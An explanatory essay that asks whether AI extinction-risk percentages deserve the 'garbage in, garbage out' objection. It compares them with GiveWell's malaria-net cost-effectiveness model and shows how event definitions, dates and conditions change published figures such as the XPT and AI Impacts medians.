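# Is the "garbage in, garbage out" objection fair to estimates of existential risk?

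## The objection, the reply and the terms they use

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out, or that it permanently loses most of what its future could have held. Some people who build artificial intelligence, or write about it, put a percentage on the chance that AI brings this about. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several such figures: around 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 20 percent from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. (Amodei's figure is for a catastrophic outcome, which need not mean extinction.)

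Charities use a different sort of number, such as the cost of saving a life. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates this at about $5,500 for malaria nets from the Against Malaria Foundation. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert about 67,000 deaths. Dividing the grant by the expected deaths averted gives roughly $4,100 per death, though GiveWell has not published that figure.

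People use both numbers to decide where money and effort should go, so the two get compared. The mathematician Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. A donor could compare those eight million lives with the 67,000 from the nets. Critics object to this comparison. GiveWell usually starts from randomized trials and then makes adjustments, as its *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* explains, whereas the journalist Shendruk (2026) calls an extinction figure "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. This complaint is usually shortened to "garbage in, garbage out".

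The phrase comes from computing and makes a claim about calculations: a correct procedure applied to bad inputs gives bad outputs, however careful the procedure. Gowers's sum shows how this works. The world has a little over eight billion people, and a thousandth of that is a little over eight million, so the multiplication is fine. The population figure is fine too. All the doubt sits in the 0.1 percent, and if the true reduction were a thousand times smaller, the same multiplication would give about eight thousand lives. (Gowers offers the sum as a conditional, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk.)

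A critic who says "garbage in, garbage out" still has to show that a given input is garbage, because the phrase, taken strictly, means only that bad inputs produce bad outputs. People who use it against extinction estimates usually mean much more than that.

### Four charges in one phrase

The basic objection is that the inputs aren't based on data. Shendruk writes that rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on a century of aviation, but AI has never caused an extinction, and a method is useless without data to put into it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They examine comparisons forecasters have tried, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many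 people. They argue that none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Plenty of data may not help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (2026), the blogger titotal uses the example of terrorism. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that the death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists wipe out humanity in the next fifty years. titotal did this extrapolation to show why nobody should take it seriously. The recorded death tolls span about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller.

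A separate charge is that the finished number hides all this, since "$5,500" and "20 percent" look equally solid. Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before they used that word. But this charge concerns presentation, and an honest forecaster can address it by admitting how uncertain the number is. Hinton, who had given an estimate himself, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

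Another complaint is that nobody can check the forecasts. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score them, and if it doesn't, a forecaster who said 20 percent can reply that she gave survival an 80 percent chance. The net estimates are easier to check. GiveWell used a national health survey from 2023–24 and found that earlier net campaigns in the Congo had reduced malaria and child deaths by about as much as it had predicted, though it has not yet had that analysis peer reviewed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions can replace a direct check. Few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

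The last charge is that people trust the number more than its basis warrants. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a government acts on the number, because a state that restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them an explanation, and a probability alone isn't one. Shendruk objects that only the expert's reputation supports the number.

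An example from September 2026 shows how loosely people can quote such a figure once it is public. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that he put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent "within the next decade". The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this correctly in its body, but the summary at the top read "this decade". Shendruk, while attacking the number, wrote "by 2030". Both versions shortened the period from ten years to about four but kept the 10 percent.

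These charges are independent. Someone could accept that the data are missing and still think that a person who clearly labels a guess as a guess is neither hiding anything nor claiming authority. Defenders of the estimates start from roughly this position.

### The reply

Suppose a donor has to choose between giving $276 million to malaria nets, AI safety research or something else. Whichever she picks, she acts as though the risk from AI is either big enough to matter or too small to matter. She still makes that judgement if she declines to state a probability, but nobody else can see it. If she writes down 20 percent and her reasons, a critic can challenge each reason, say how much the number should change, and ask whether the decision should change too.

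The blogger Scott Alexander gave an early statement of this view in Slate Star Codex's *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). He argues, modestly, that an inaccurate number can still be informative. If you say that your computer has a 5 percent chance of breaking down this month, you may be wrong by a factor of four, but you have still told your listener that the chance is far below 99 percent. His more interesting argument compares the made-up number with intuition, which people would otherwise use.

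His example is a doctor reading a positive mammogram. In the usual version of the problem, 1 percent of the women tested have breast cancer, and the test detects 80 percent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6 percent of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer and test positive, and about 95 healthy women test positive too. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or 7.8 percent. Most doctors say about 80 percent. Now suppose a doctor has forgotten the 1 percent figure and makes up 3 percent instead. The same calculation gives about 20 percent, which is wrong but much closer than her intuition would have been.

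So the doctor can start with a bad input and still reach a better answer than she would have without the calculation. This is a counterexample to the careless use of "garbage in, garbage out", but it depends on the doctor inventing only one input. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate come from data, and much of the improvement in her answer comes from them. It is much less clear that an estimate of extinction from AI contains any measured input that could improve it in the same way.

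titotal presses a related point. Every estimate of existential risk involves some invention, on this account, and an invented number will probably be a poor one, so anyone who uses such numbers should keep track of which parts came from data. titotal ends up thinking that these estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform. Alexander grants some of this. In the comments under the Slate Star Codex essay he agrees that people need to label made-up numbers as made up, and the essay itself warns that arithmetic of this kind can talk a person into giving everything she owns to a cult.

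Alexander returned to the subject in 2024 in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, this time arguing against people who deny that a one-off event can have a probability. Everyone accepts sentences like "humanity probably won't land on Mars before 2050". But "unlikely" covers both a 5 percent chance and a 25 percent chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each. Alexander thinks a percentage is the same kind of statement as "unlikely", but more precise.

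Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept this. They say they have no objection in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. Their complaint is empirical, that these particular forecasts are too unreliable and too poorly justified for public policy. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the forecasters know anything that should influence government policy.

The reply still applies in part to Narayanan and Kapoor. They advise governments against restricting AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. That is also a judgement about the risk, expressed in words, and a reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of it if the uncertainty is as bad as they say. They prefer policies that help across a range of possible risk levels, which avoids part of this difficulty, but their claim about restrictions is still open to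 it.

### Probability, and what lies behind a number

Some of the disagreement arises because "probability" has two meanings. A frequency-based probability is calculated from how often an outcome occurred in comparable cases. If 40 of the last 100 balls drawn from an urn were white, for example, the next one has about a 40 percent chance of being white. A subjective probability measures how strongly someone expects an event, given what they know, such as a 45 percent chance that people will land on Mars before 2050.

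A forecaster's reference class is the set of past cases she treats as comparable. A car insurer might use all drivers in the same city, then narrow the class by age or type of car. No rule determines the one correct class, so even the insurer must use some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and describe the difference between car accidents and AI as one of degree. They say that switching datasets might change an estimate of accident risk by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate.

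The inputs to estimates for malaria nets fall partway along the same scale. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* says that its malaria death rate comes from a model based on limited data, and GiveWell thinks its figure for malaria's share of young children's deaths could be off by 30 percent either way. By contrast, in a survey that titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a spread of ten orders of magnitude.

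Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, if a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events she calls 20 percent likely occur. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, so a single estimate of the probability of extinction can't be well or poorly calibrated.

Uncertainty is deep when the parties don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. A throw of a fair die is uncertain but not deeply so, since everyone accepts the same model. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, provides an example of deep uncertainty. Superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median probability of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3 percent. The participants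 had months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

You can't tell from a percentage which of these situations it came from. Alexander illustrates this with coins in the Astral Codex Ten essay. The chance of heads is 50 percent for a coin you know is fair, and also for a coin you believe is biased when you have no idea which way. He thinks this is harmless, because anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask. For extinction estimates, most of the work is in finding that out, and it helps to have names for the two possible answers.

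A rough estimate is an imprecise number that someone derives from stated reasons and would change in response to evidence they have named. A vibe is a number that someone gives to express an attitude, without deriving it from reasons or naming evidence that would change it.

titotal has a good example of a vibe. A man called Ed hears the question of how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a caldera-forming eruption, the very largest kind, in the next fifty years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes, feels that it would be arrogant to be 99 percent sure of anything, and says 5 percent. His number expresses humility. For a rough estimate of the same thing, start from the three such eruptions that geologists have found at Yellowstone, spaced about 700,000 years apart on average. Fifty divided by 700,000 is 1 in 14,000, the figure that titotal gives as the best scientific answer. Three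 eruptions are very few, and the volcano may not keep to any schedule, so the number is imprecise. But a reader can see where it came from, and a fourth eruption in the rock record would change it.

Whether a number is a vibe or a rough estimate doesn't depend on its accuracy or its size. A vibe can be right by luck, and a careful rough estimate can rest on a mistaken premise. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment to the cause. A figure of 20 percent given for that reason is a vibe, and so is a figure of 0.001 percent given because someone finds the subject silly.

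## How the cost of saving a life with malaria nets is estimated

GiveWell calculates the cost of saving a life by multiplying several inputs: how many children the money reaches, how long the nets last, how many of those children malaria would otherwise kill, and what share of those deaths the nets prevent. It can't observe the cost directly, because nobody can identify which children would have died without a net.

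When GiveWell described its $276 million grant in August 2026, it was still finishing the detailed report. The most recent calculation it has set out line by line is for Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In August 2025 GiveWell recommended $9.6 million to deliver 4.4 million nets there. An earlier grant had paid for the nets themselves. GiveWell treats a dollar spent on delivery as buying the same share of the campaign as a dollar spent on nets, so one calculation covers both.

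### From dollars to deaths averted

The calculation starts with $24, the cost of getting one child under five to sleep under a net. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) breaks down a similar figure for Uganda. Each net costs $4.25 to buy and deliver, people use 63 percent of the nets, 1.8 people sleep under each one in use, and 17 percent of those people are under five. It therefore takes about 5.2 nets to cover one child under five, at a cost of about $22.

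The rest of the Ituri calculation goes like this:

- At $24 each, $9.6 million reaches 400,000 children under five.
- About 24 percent of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves roughly 300,000.
- Each net gives 1.5 years of effective protection, so the grant buys about 456,000 child-years.
- Malaria would kill 1.1 percent of unprotected children each year, or about 5,000 over those child-years.
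- Nets prevent half of these deaths, or about 2,500.

Dividing the grant by 2,500 gives about $3,800 per young child saved. After adding older people and discounting for what could go wrong, GiveWell reaches a final figure of $3,700 per life. That is lower than its $5,500 estimate for nets in general, mainly because malaria kills so many children in Ituri.

GiveWell also compares programmes with a benchmark, which in its earlier reports is the value of giving cash to poor households. It estimates that the Ituri campaign is 16 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. The table shows GiveWell's best guess for each main input, the range it considers most plausible, and how much the estimate of 16 would change if only that input changed.

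In the last column, "measured" means someone counted or tested the thing itself. "Extrapolated" means GiveWell applied a measurement from another place or period, or a measurement of something related. "Judged" means staff chose a number that seemed reasonable. The labels aren't GiveWell's, and some inputs need more than one.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Multiple of benchmark | Basis |
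|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | 21 to 13 | Measured prices and surveys, judged discounts |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18 to 14 | Extrapolated |
| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11 to 21 | Extrapolated |
| Yearly malaria death rate, under-fives | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6 to 25 | Extrapolated |
| Malaria deaths that nets prevent | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13 to 19 | Measured in trials, then extrapolated |
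| Other benefits and drawbacks | +53% | +42% to +63% | 15 to 17 | Judged |
| Problems with delivery and monitoring | -25% | -50% to 0% | 11 to 21 | Judged |
| Money that other funders would have given | -4% | -6% to -1% | 15 to 16 | Judged |

The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so GiveWell expects the true value to fall outside each of them about half the time. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that the ranges are themselves judgements based on staff members' beliefs, partly because most inputs have no statistical margin of error.

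The malaria death rate has the widest range, and it doesn't come from a trial. Records of causes of death are unreliable in the countries where malaria is common. For the national grant, GiveWell averaged three estimates of the share of Congolese children who die before age five (6.8, 9.0 and 9.3 percent) and got 8.4 percent. It attributes 35.5 percent of those deaths directly to malaria, then adds 0.569 of a death for each one because malaria also weakens children who later die of something else, which brings the total to 56 percent.

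An estimate for a single province needs a further adjustment. Because the provincial data are noisy, GiveWell moves its estimates for provinces in the Congo only a quarter of the way from the national average towards the provincial data, a fraction it chose by judgement.

The figure for years of protection has a firmer basis. For its 2023 report, GiveWell collected 11 field studies, from ten countries, of how one brand of net wears out. It concluded that a net gives 98 percent of full protection in its first year, 77 percent in its second and 52 percent in its third, which adds up to 2.27 years of full protection. It then lowered this figure to account for cheaper brands, for old nets that people throw away when new ones arrive, and for the Congo, where nets wear out faster. The Congo's 2023–24 health survey supports the adjustment for faster wear. GiveWell found that more than 80 percent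 of Congolese babies slept under a net just after a campaign, but only about half did two years later.

### What the trials measured

The evidence that nets work comes from a 2018 review by Pryce and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. According to GiveWell, the review covers 23 randomized trials from 1985 to 2002, most of them from the 1990s. Twelve compared treated nets with no nets, and the others compared treated nets with untreated ones.

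Five of the trials that compared nets with no nets recorded child deaths from all causes, which fell by 17 percent (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 23 percent). Five trials, only one of which was in the first group, counted malaria cases, which fell by 45 percent (36 to 52 percent).

GiveWell starts from the 45 percent fall in malaria cases rather than the 17 percent fall in deaths from all causes. The fall in all deaths depends on the share of child deaths caused by malaria in the trial villages, and that share varies between places and has changed since the 1990s. GiveWell therefore applies the effect on malaria alone to the current malaria death rate in each place. This requires the extra assumption that nets cut malaria deaths by the same proportion as malaria cases. Two trials that looked at severe malaria give this assumption some support, because severe cases fell by 44 percent.

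The 45 percent reduction is an average over everyone who was offered a net, and only about 70 percent of them used one. Dividing 45 by 0.7 gives a 64 percent reduction for children who sleep under a net. GiveWell then has to bring this figure up to date.

The age of the trials matters mainly because mosquitoes have become much more resistant to insecticide since the 1990s. Researchers measure resistance by exposing wild mosquitoes to the insecticide and counting how many die. In Uganda, the proportion that die is now about 38 percent of what GiveWell assumes it was in the trials. GiveWell attributes 27 percent of a net's protection to the physical barrier, which still works against resistant mosquitoes. A standard net there therefore keeps that 27 percent plus 38 percent of the remaining 73 percent, making it about 55 percent as effective as it used to be.

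Newer nets contain piperonyl butoxide, a chemical that restores most of the insecticide's effect. GiveWell thinks these nets work as intended in 82 percent of Uganda, where they lose only 4 percent of the original protection. The average loss across the whole country is 11 percent. That loss and two small discounts for the quality and relevance of the trials reduce the 64 percent to 51 percent for Uganda. The figure for Ituri is 50 percent.

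The trials differed from today's campaigns in other ways too. In most of the trials that compared nets with no nets, researchers re-treated the nets with insecticide every six months, and in some they sent people to check that families were using them properly. None of the trials measured results beyond two years, whereas today's nets usually have to last about three. So the trials are strong evidence that nets prevent malaria, but they don't directly show how much a net will help in Ituri now.

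GiveWell partly addressed this by checking its predictions against the 2023–24 survey. *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* reports that in rural areas with a lot of malaria, children born in the year after a net campaign had 16 percent lower mortality than children born just before one. GiveWell's model predicts a fall of at most about 14 percent in such places. The agreement is encouraging, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this result alone can't rule out that the campaigns had no effect. A joint test on all the groups born after a campaign gave stronger evidence of an effect. The check still tested the model in the right country, some twenty years after the last trial, and could have shown that the model was wrong.

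### The judged inputs at work

The discounts for the trials are the simplest example. GiveWell takes off 5 percent because published studies tend to overstate effects, and another 5 percent for any differences between the trials and real campaigns. It did not calculate either number. GiveWell has no specific complaint about the trials but thinks some discount is prudent.

Net use in Ituri was harder to estimate. An outside organisation had advised against giving the province priority, because surveys put its net use in the lowest fifth of Congolese provinces. GiveWell suspected that the latest survey teams had visited just before or during a campaign, when the old nets had worn out. The Against Malaria Foundation's own monitoring had found 72 percent of nets in use after 18 months, compared with 77 percent nationally. GiveWell compromised by taking its estimate for the Congo and cutting it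 by 15 percent, to 62 percent, for Ituri. This figure is a guess, but GiveWell has said what would show it to be wrong by recording a 40 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, it will have concluded that net use in Ituri is more than 10 percent below the national average.

For people over five, GiveWell takes the ratio of malaria deaths in that group to deaths among younger children from global estimates, and applies it to the number of young children saved. In Ituri, people over five account for 17 percent of the benefits and young children for 63 percent. Converting those shares back into deaths requires GiveWell's moral weights, the values it assigns to each outcome. In the 2023 report, one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. Preventing the death of a child under five counts for 116 units, and preventing an older person's death counts for 73.

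With these weights, the 17 percent comes to about 1,100 deaths on top of the 2,500. Reducing the total by the last two adjustments in the table, and by 1 percent for a smaller one, leaves about 2,550 deaths, or $3,760 each. This reconstruction isn't GiveWell's own working, but its result is close to the published $3,700.

The moral weights are value judgments. Someone who thinks an adult's death is as bad as a child's would choose different weights from GiveWell's, and neither would be making a factual mistake. The weights affect how nets rank against other programmes, but not how many deaths GiveWell expects nets to prevent. The same is true of the remaining 21 percent of the benefits, which is extra income that children earn later in life because they had less malaria. The evidence for this extra income comes from two studies of old eradication campaigns in the Americas and India, and in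 2023 GiveWell trusted it so little that it discounted the result by 70 percent.

GiveWell also has to guess what would have happened without its money. If another funder would have paid for the Ituri campaign, GiveWell's grant mostly frees that funder's money for something else. GiveWell put the chance of this at 15 percent in 2024. It lowered the figure to 5 percent after the United States cut foreign aid and the Global Fund, one of the largest funders of malaria programmes, had to reduce its grants. For a campaign in Zambia, GiveWell put the chance at 25 percent and said it could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent.

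These are subjective probabilities of one-off events. GiveWell chooses them after talking to the funders and looking at what they did before. Critics object to the same kind of estimate when the subject is extinction.

### Where GiveWell doubts its own figures

When an evaluator compares many programmes and funds the one that looks best, she is likely to have overestimated how good it is. This problem is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten programmes each cost $5,000 per life saved, and she estimates each cost with some random error. Her estimates might run from $3,000 to $8,000. She funds the programme that looks cheapest, expects to pay $3,000 per life, and pays $5,000. This can happen even if she isn't biased about any single programme, because by choosing the lowest estimate she chose the one that most understated the cost. The noisier her evidence is, the more she will underestimate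 the cost of the programme she funds.

Noah Haber, who won a prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, argued that GiveWell was exposed to this. He wanted it to calculate a full range for each programme and decide by a figure near the bottom, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined because it already makes sceptical adjustments to the individual inputs and thinks a second discount would penalise uncertain programmes twice. Some of its adjustments are large. One trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult income by 10 percent, but GiveWell counts only 13 percent of that effect because nobody has replicated it and it seems implausibly large. The discounts for nets are small because nets have been tested in more and better trials.

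This answer works only if the adjustments are about the right size. GiveWell concedes that it usually can't check whether they are, because it never learns the true value of most inputs. It also admits it hadn't been sceptical enough about some of them.

Insecticide resistance is the clearest case. Tests of how many mosquitoes the insecticide kills are so noisy that in many countries the results range from 0 to 100 percent. GiveWell had averaged the tests within each country, so it reduced its estimate of the nets' effect by 59 percent in Chad and by 14 percent in Nigeria. The two countries are neighbours, and mosquitoes don't differ that much across a border. GiveWell concluded that the difference was probably mostly noise and might have led it to steer money away from Chad by mistake.

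The malaria death rate had a similar problem. GiveWell had relied almost entirely on one set of global estimates until an internal review found that other sources sometimes disagreed substantially. Bringing those sources in raised its figure for Chad by 72 percent. So both inputs had made nets in Chad look worse than GiveWell now thinks they are. (The optimizer's curse concerns overestimates of the programmes that get funded, but the same noise can also hide a good programme.)

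The 2023 model erred in the other direction by assuming that only 5 to 10 percent of people would have had nets anyway. That was the share in the trials' control groups, but GiveWell said at the time that 20 percent was more likely. The Ituri calculation uses 24 percent.

### How wrong the answer could be

If the seven inputs in the table that affect the cost per life were all at the pessimistic end of their ranges in Ituri, the same calculation would give about $37,000 per life, ten times the published figure. Among other things, the nets would cost more, wear out sooner and prevent fewer deaths, and malaria would be rarer. A single input could turn out worse than its range allows, but it would take a lot of bad luck for all seven to be this bad together.

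The error stays within about a factor of ten partly because data limit what GiveWell can reasonably guess. The trials make it hard to believe that nets barely work. Malaria can't kill more children than die of all causes, and household surveys count those deaths reasonably well.

The other part relies on guesses. Suppose the 5 percent chance that another funder would have paid for Ituri should have been 50 percent, a tenfold error in a subjective probability. If the adjustment grows in proportion, the cost per life rises from $3,700 to about $6,000, which would matter to a donor but wouldn't make nets a bad buy. The error is limited because the guess only adjusts a result based on a measured effect. An estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is itself a subjective probability, so a tenfold error in the guess makes the whole estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

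## What question a probability of extinction answers

GiveWell's figure of $3,700 per life in Ituri refers to a particular campaign, province and set of deaths. People who put a percentage on extinction from AI often leave out such details. To judge a figure such as 20 percent, a reader needs to know what event it refers to, by what date, what it is conditional on, and what the forecaster assumes people will do to prevent the event.

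Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that someone builds AI more capable than people this century. If that happens and nobody tries to prevent a disaster, she gives a 20 percent chance that the AI kills everyone. She also expects people to try, and thinks their work will remove three-quarters of the danger. Without changing any of these beliefs, she could honestly give four different probabilities of extinction, depending on what she assumes: 20 percent assuming that someone builds the AI and nobody tries to make it safe, 12 percent assuming only that nobody tries, 5 percent assuming only that someone builds it, and 3 percent assuming neither.

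The table lists some well-known figures. The XPT's wording comes from Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's forecasts about AI with the Forecasting Research Institute. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its row comes from the edition published in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hubinger's figure is from the L.A. Times, and the last row is from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

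| Who gave the figure | Event | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI will "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| XPT AI experts | The same | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None | 10% (median) |
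| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| AI researchers, according to Axios | "AI catastrophe" | None | 10%, 20% or more |

As quoted, none of these comes with a condition or an assumption about how people will respond.

### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

The XPT's threshold is very hard to meet, because 99.99994 percent of people have died if only 5,000 of eight billion survive. Several teams gave this as a reason for a low estimate. One noted that about ten thousand people live in tribes with no outside contact, and another doubted that even a dangerous AI would search every small island for survivors.

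Some forecasters may have had a smaller disaster in mind. In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), Vasco Grilo wrote that many people were probably picturing the loss of 99 to 99.99 percent of humanity, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. Grilo thinks this is much more likely than a fall to 5,000.

The AI Impacts question is broader because it also counts outcomes in which AI systems permanently take control but leave everyone alive, so a researcher can answer 10 percent while expecting no one to die. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have stayed nearly identical between editions, so the editions can be compared. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the 2023 median answer as 5 percent and the mean as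 16.2 percent. In the new edition, which uses answers from December 2024, the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent.

The median doubled, but the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and if most of those near the middle choose either 5 or 10 percent, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The 2023 results fit this explanation. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that 41 to 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, put the chance at about 10 percent or more. In the new edition 51 percent did, with three wordings combined. (Only a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and it thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies.)

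One of the 2023 wordings added a limit of 100 years, and the median stayed at 5 percent. Either most researchers think the danger will come within a century if it comes at all, or they didn't pay much attention to the limit. Another question was how good or bad it would be for humans if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example.

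News reports can switch from one outcome to another within a few lines. Axios described researchers calculating the risk of human extinction, then gave odds for "catastrophe". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but he warned of an irreversible loss of control, which people might survive. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more explicit. He says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he means literally everyone on the planet dying.

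Participants in the XPT also estimated the probability of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The AI experts' median for a catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 12 percent, four times their median for extinction. The superforecasters' median was 2.13 percent, between five and six times their median for extinction. If a public figure's 20 percent is for a catastrophe of this kind, and the same ratios apply, it corresponds to a probability of extinction of about 4 or 5 percent.

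Asking about extinction instead of catastrophe can reverse the ranking of two risks. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4 percent against 2.13 percent). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38 percent against 0.074 percent).

### The date and the condition

Hubinger's figure covers ten years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports a similar one from Geoffrey Hinton, who told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent covers 78 years. Their median for 2030 was 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, so they disagree with Hubinger and Hinton much more than you would think from comparing the ten-year figures with 0.38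 percent.

Changing both the date and the event in a question can remove most of a disagreement. After the tournament the institute brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the results in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including a fall of at least half in the human population and a large drop in wellbeing. On that question the concerned group said 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing, although the wider set of outcomes must account for some of the change.

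Adding a condition can also change the estimate severalfold. The XPT's main question set no condition, so each answer combined a judgement about whether anyone will build very capable AI in time with a judgement about what will happen if they do. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems can fully replace human labour. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. Part of the increase may have arisen because the follow-up didn't define extinction. Still, the 1 percent and 6 percent figures are the better comparison for the estimate of a reader who is already sure that AGI is coming.

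### What the forecaster expects people to do

For an asteroid, it makes sense to ask how likely a sufficiently large one is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains how researchers estimate this by extrapolating from data on thousands of small impacts to impacts too large and rare for anyone to have observed. Whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid is a separate question, and titotal points out that nobody has a reliable way of answering it. But a forecaster can give the first probability without the second, because the asteroid's path doesn't depend on people until they try to change it.

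It is much harder to say what "nobody does anything" would mean for AI, since people have to build the AI in the first place. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, but also makes it worth selling. If doing nothing excludes that training, the company that built the model may have no product to release, and the risk could be lower than it is now. If doing nothing excludes only safety research, the forecaster has to decide what counts as safety research. Two forecasters with the same beliefs could decide this differently and give different probabilities.

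The XPT asked its participants what will actually happen, so they didn't have to draw the line. The reasons they gave took human responses into account. Those with low estimates expected safety research to grow, regulation to work, and people to keep AI away from critical systems. One team expected armed forces to fight back. Those with high estimates expected regulation to fail and people to hand over control because it would be more efficient. The medians of 0.38 and 3 percent therefore include guesses about how hard people will try to reduce the risk. If a government cancelled its safety work because the estimate was only 0.38 percent, it would remove one of the reasons the estimate was low.

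Kestin and Soares tried to specify the response to AI risk when they surveyed people at a Harvard event about a book Soares had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI development. The median was about 50 percent before the event and 70 percent after it, far above the 10 percent from AI researchers. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from the word "unimpeded", because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book. The word is also ambiguous, since it could mean only that there are no new laws, or also that AI companies do no safety work.

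The XPT's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 between different risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. The organisers also asked a question with a no-response baseline, in which participants divided $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. By the end of the tournament, the superforecasters were giving the largest share of that sum to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, even though they thought nuclear risk should get more in total.

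Morris proposes asking how likely an outcome is if society adopts one policy, and how likely it is if society adopts another. A forecaster might give one probability of extinction by 2100 if governments require outside safety tests and another if they don't. This avoids having to define a world with no response, and a government choosing between the policies needs to know the difference between the two probabilities.

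### Percentages and odds

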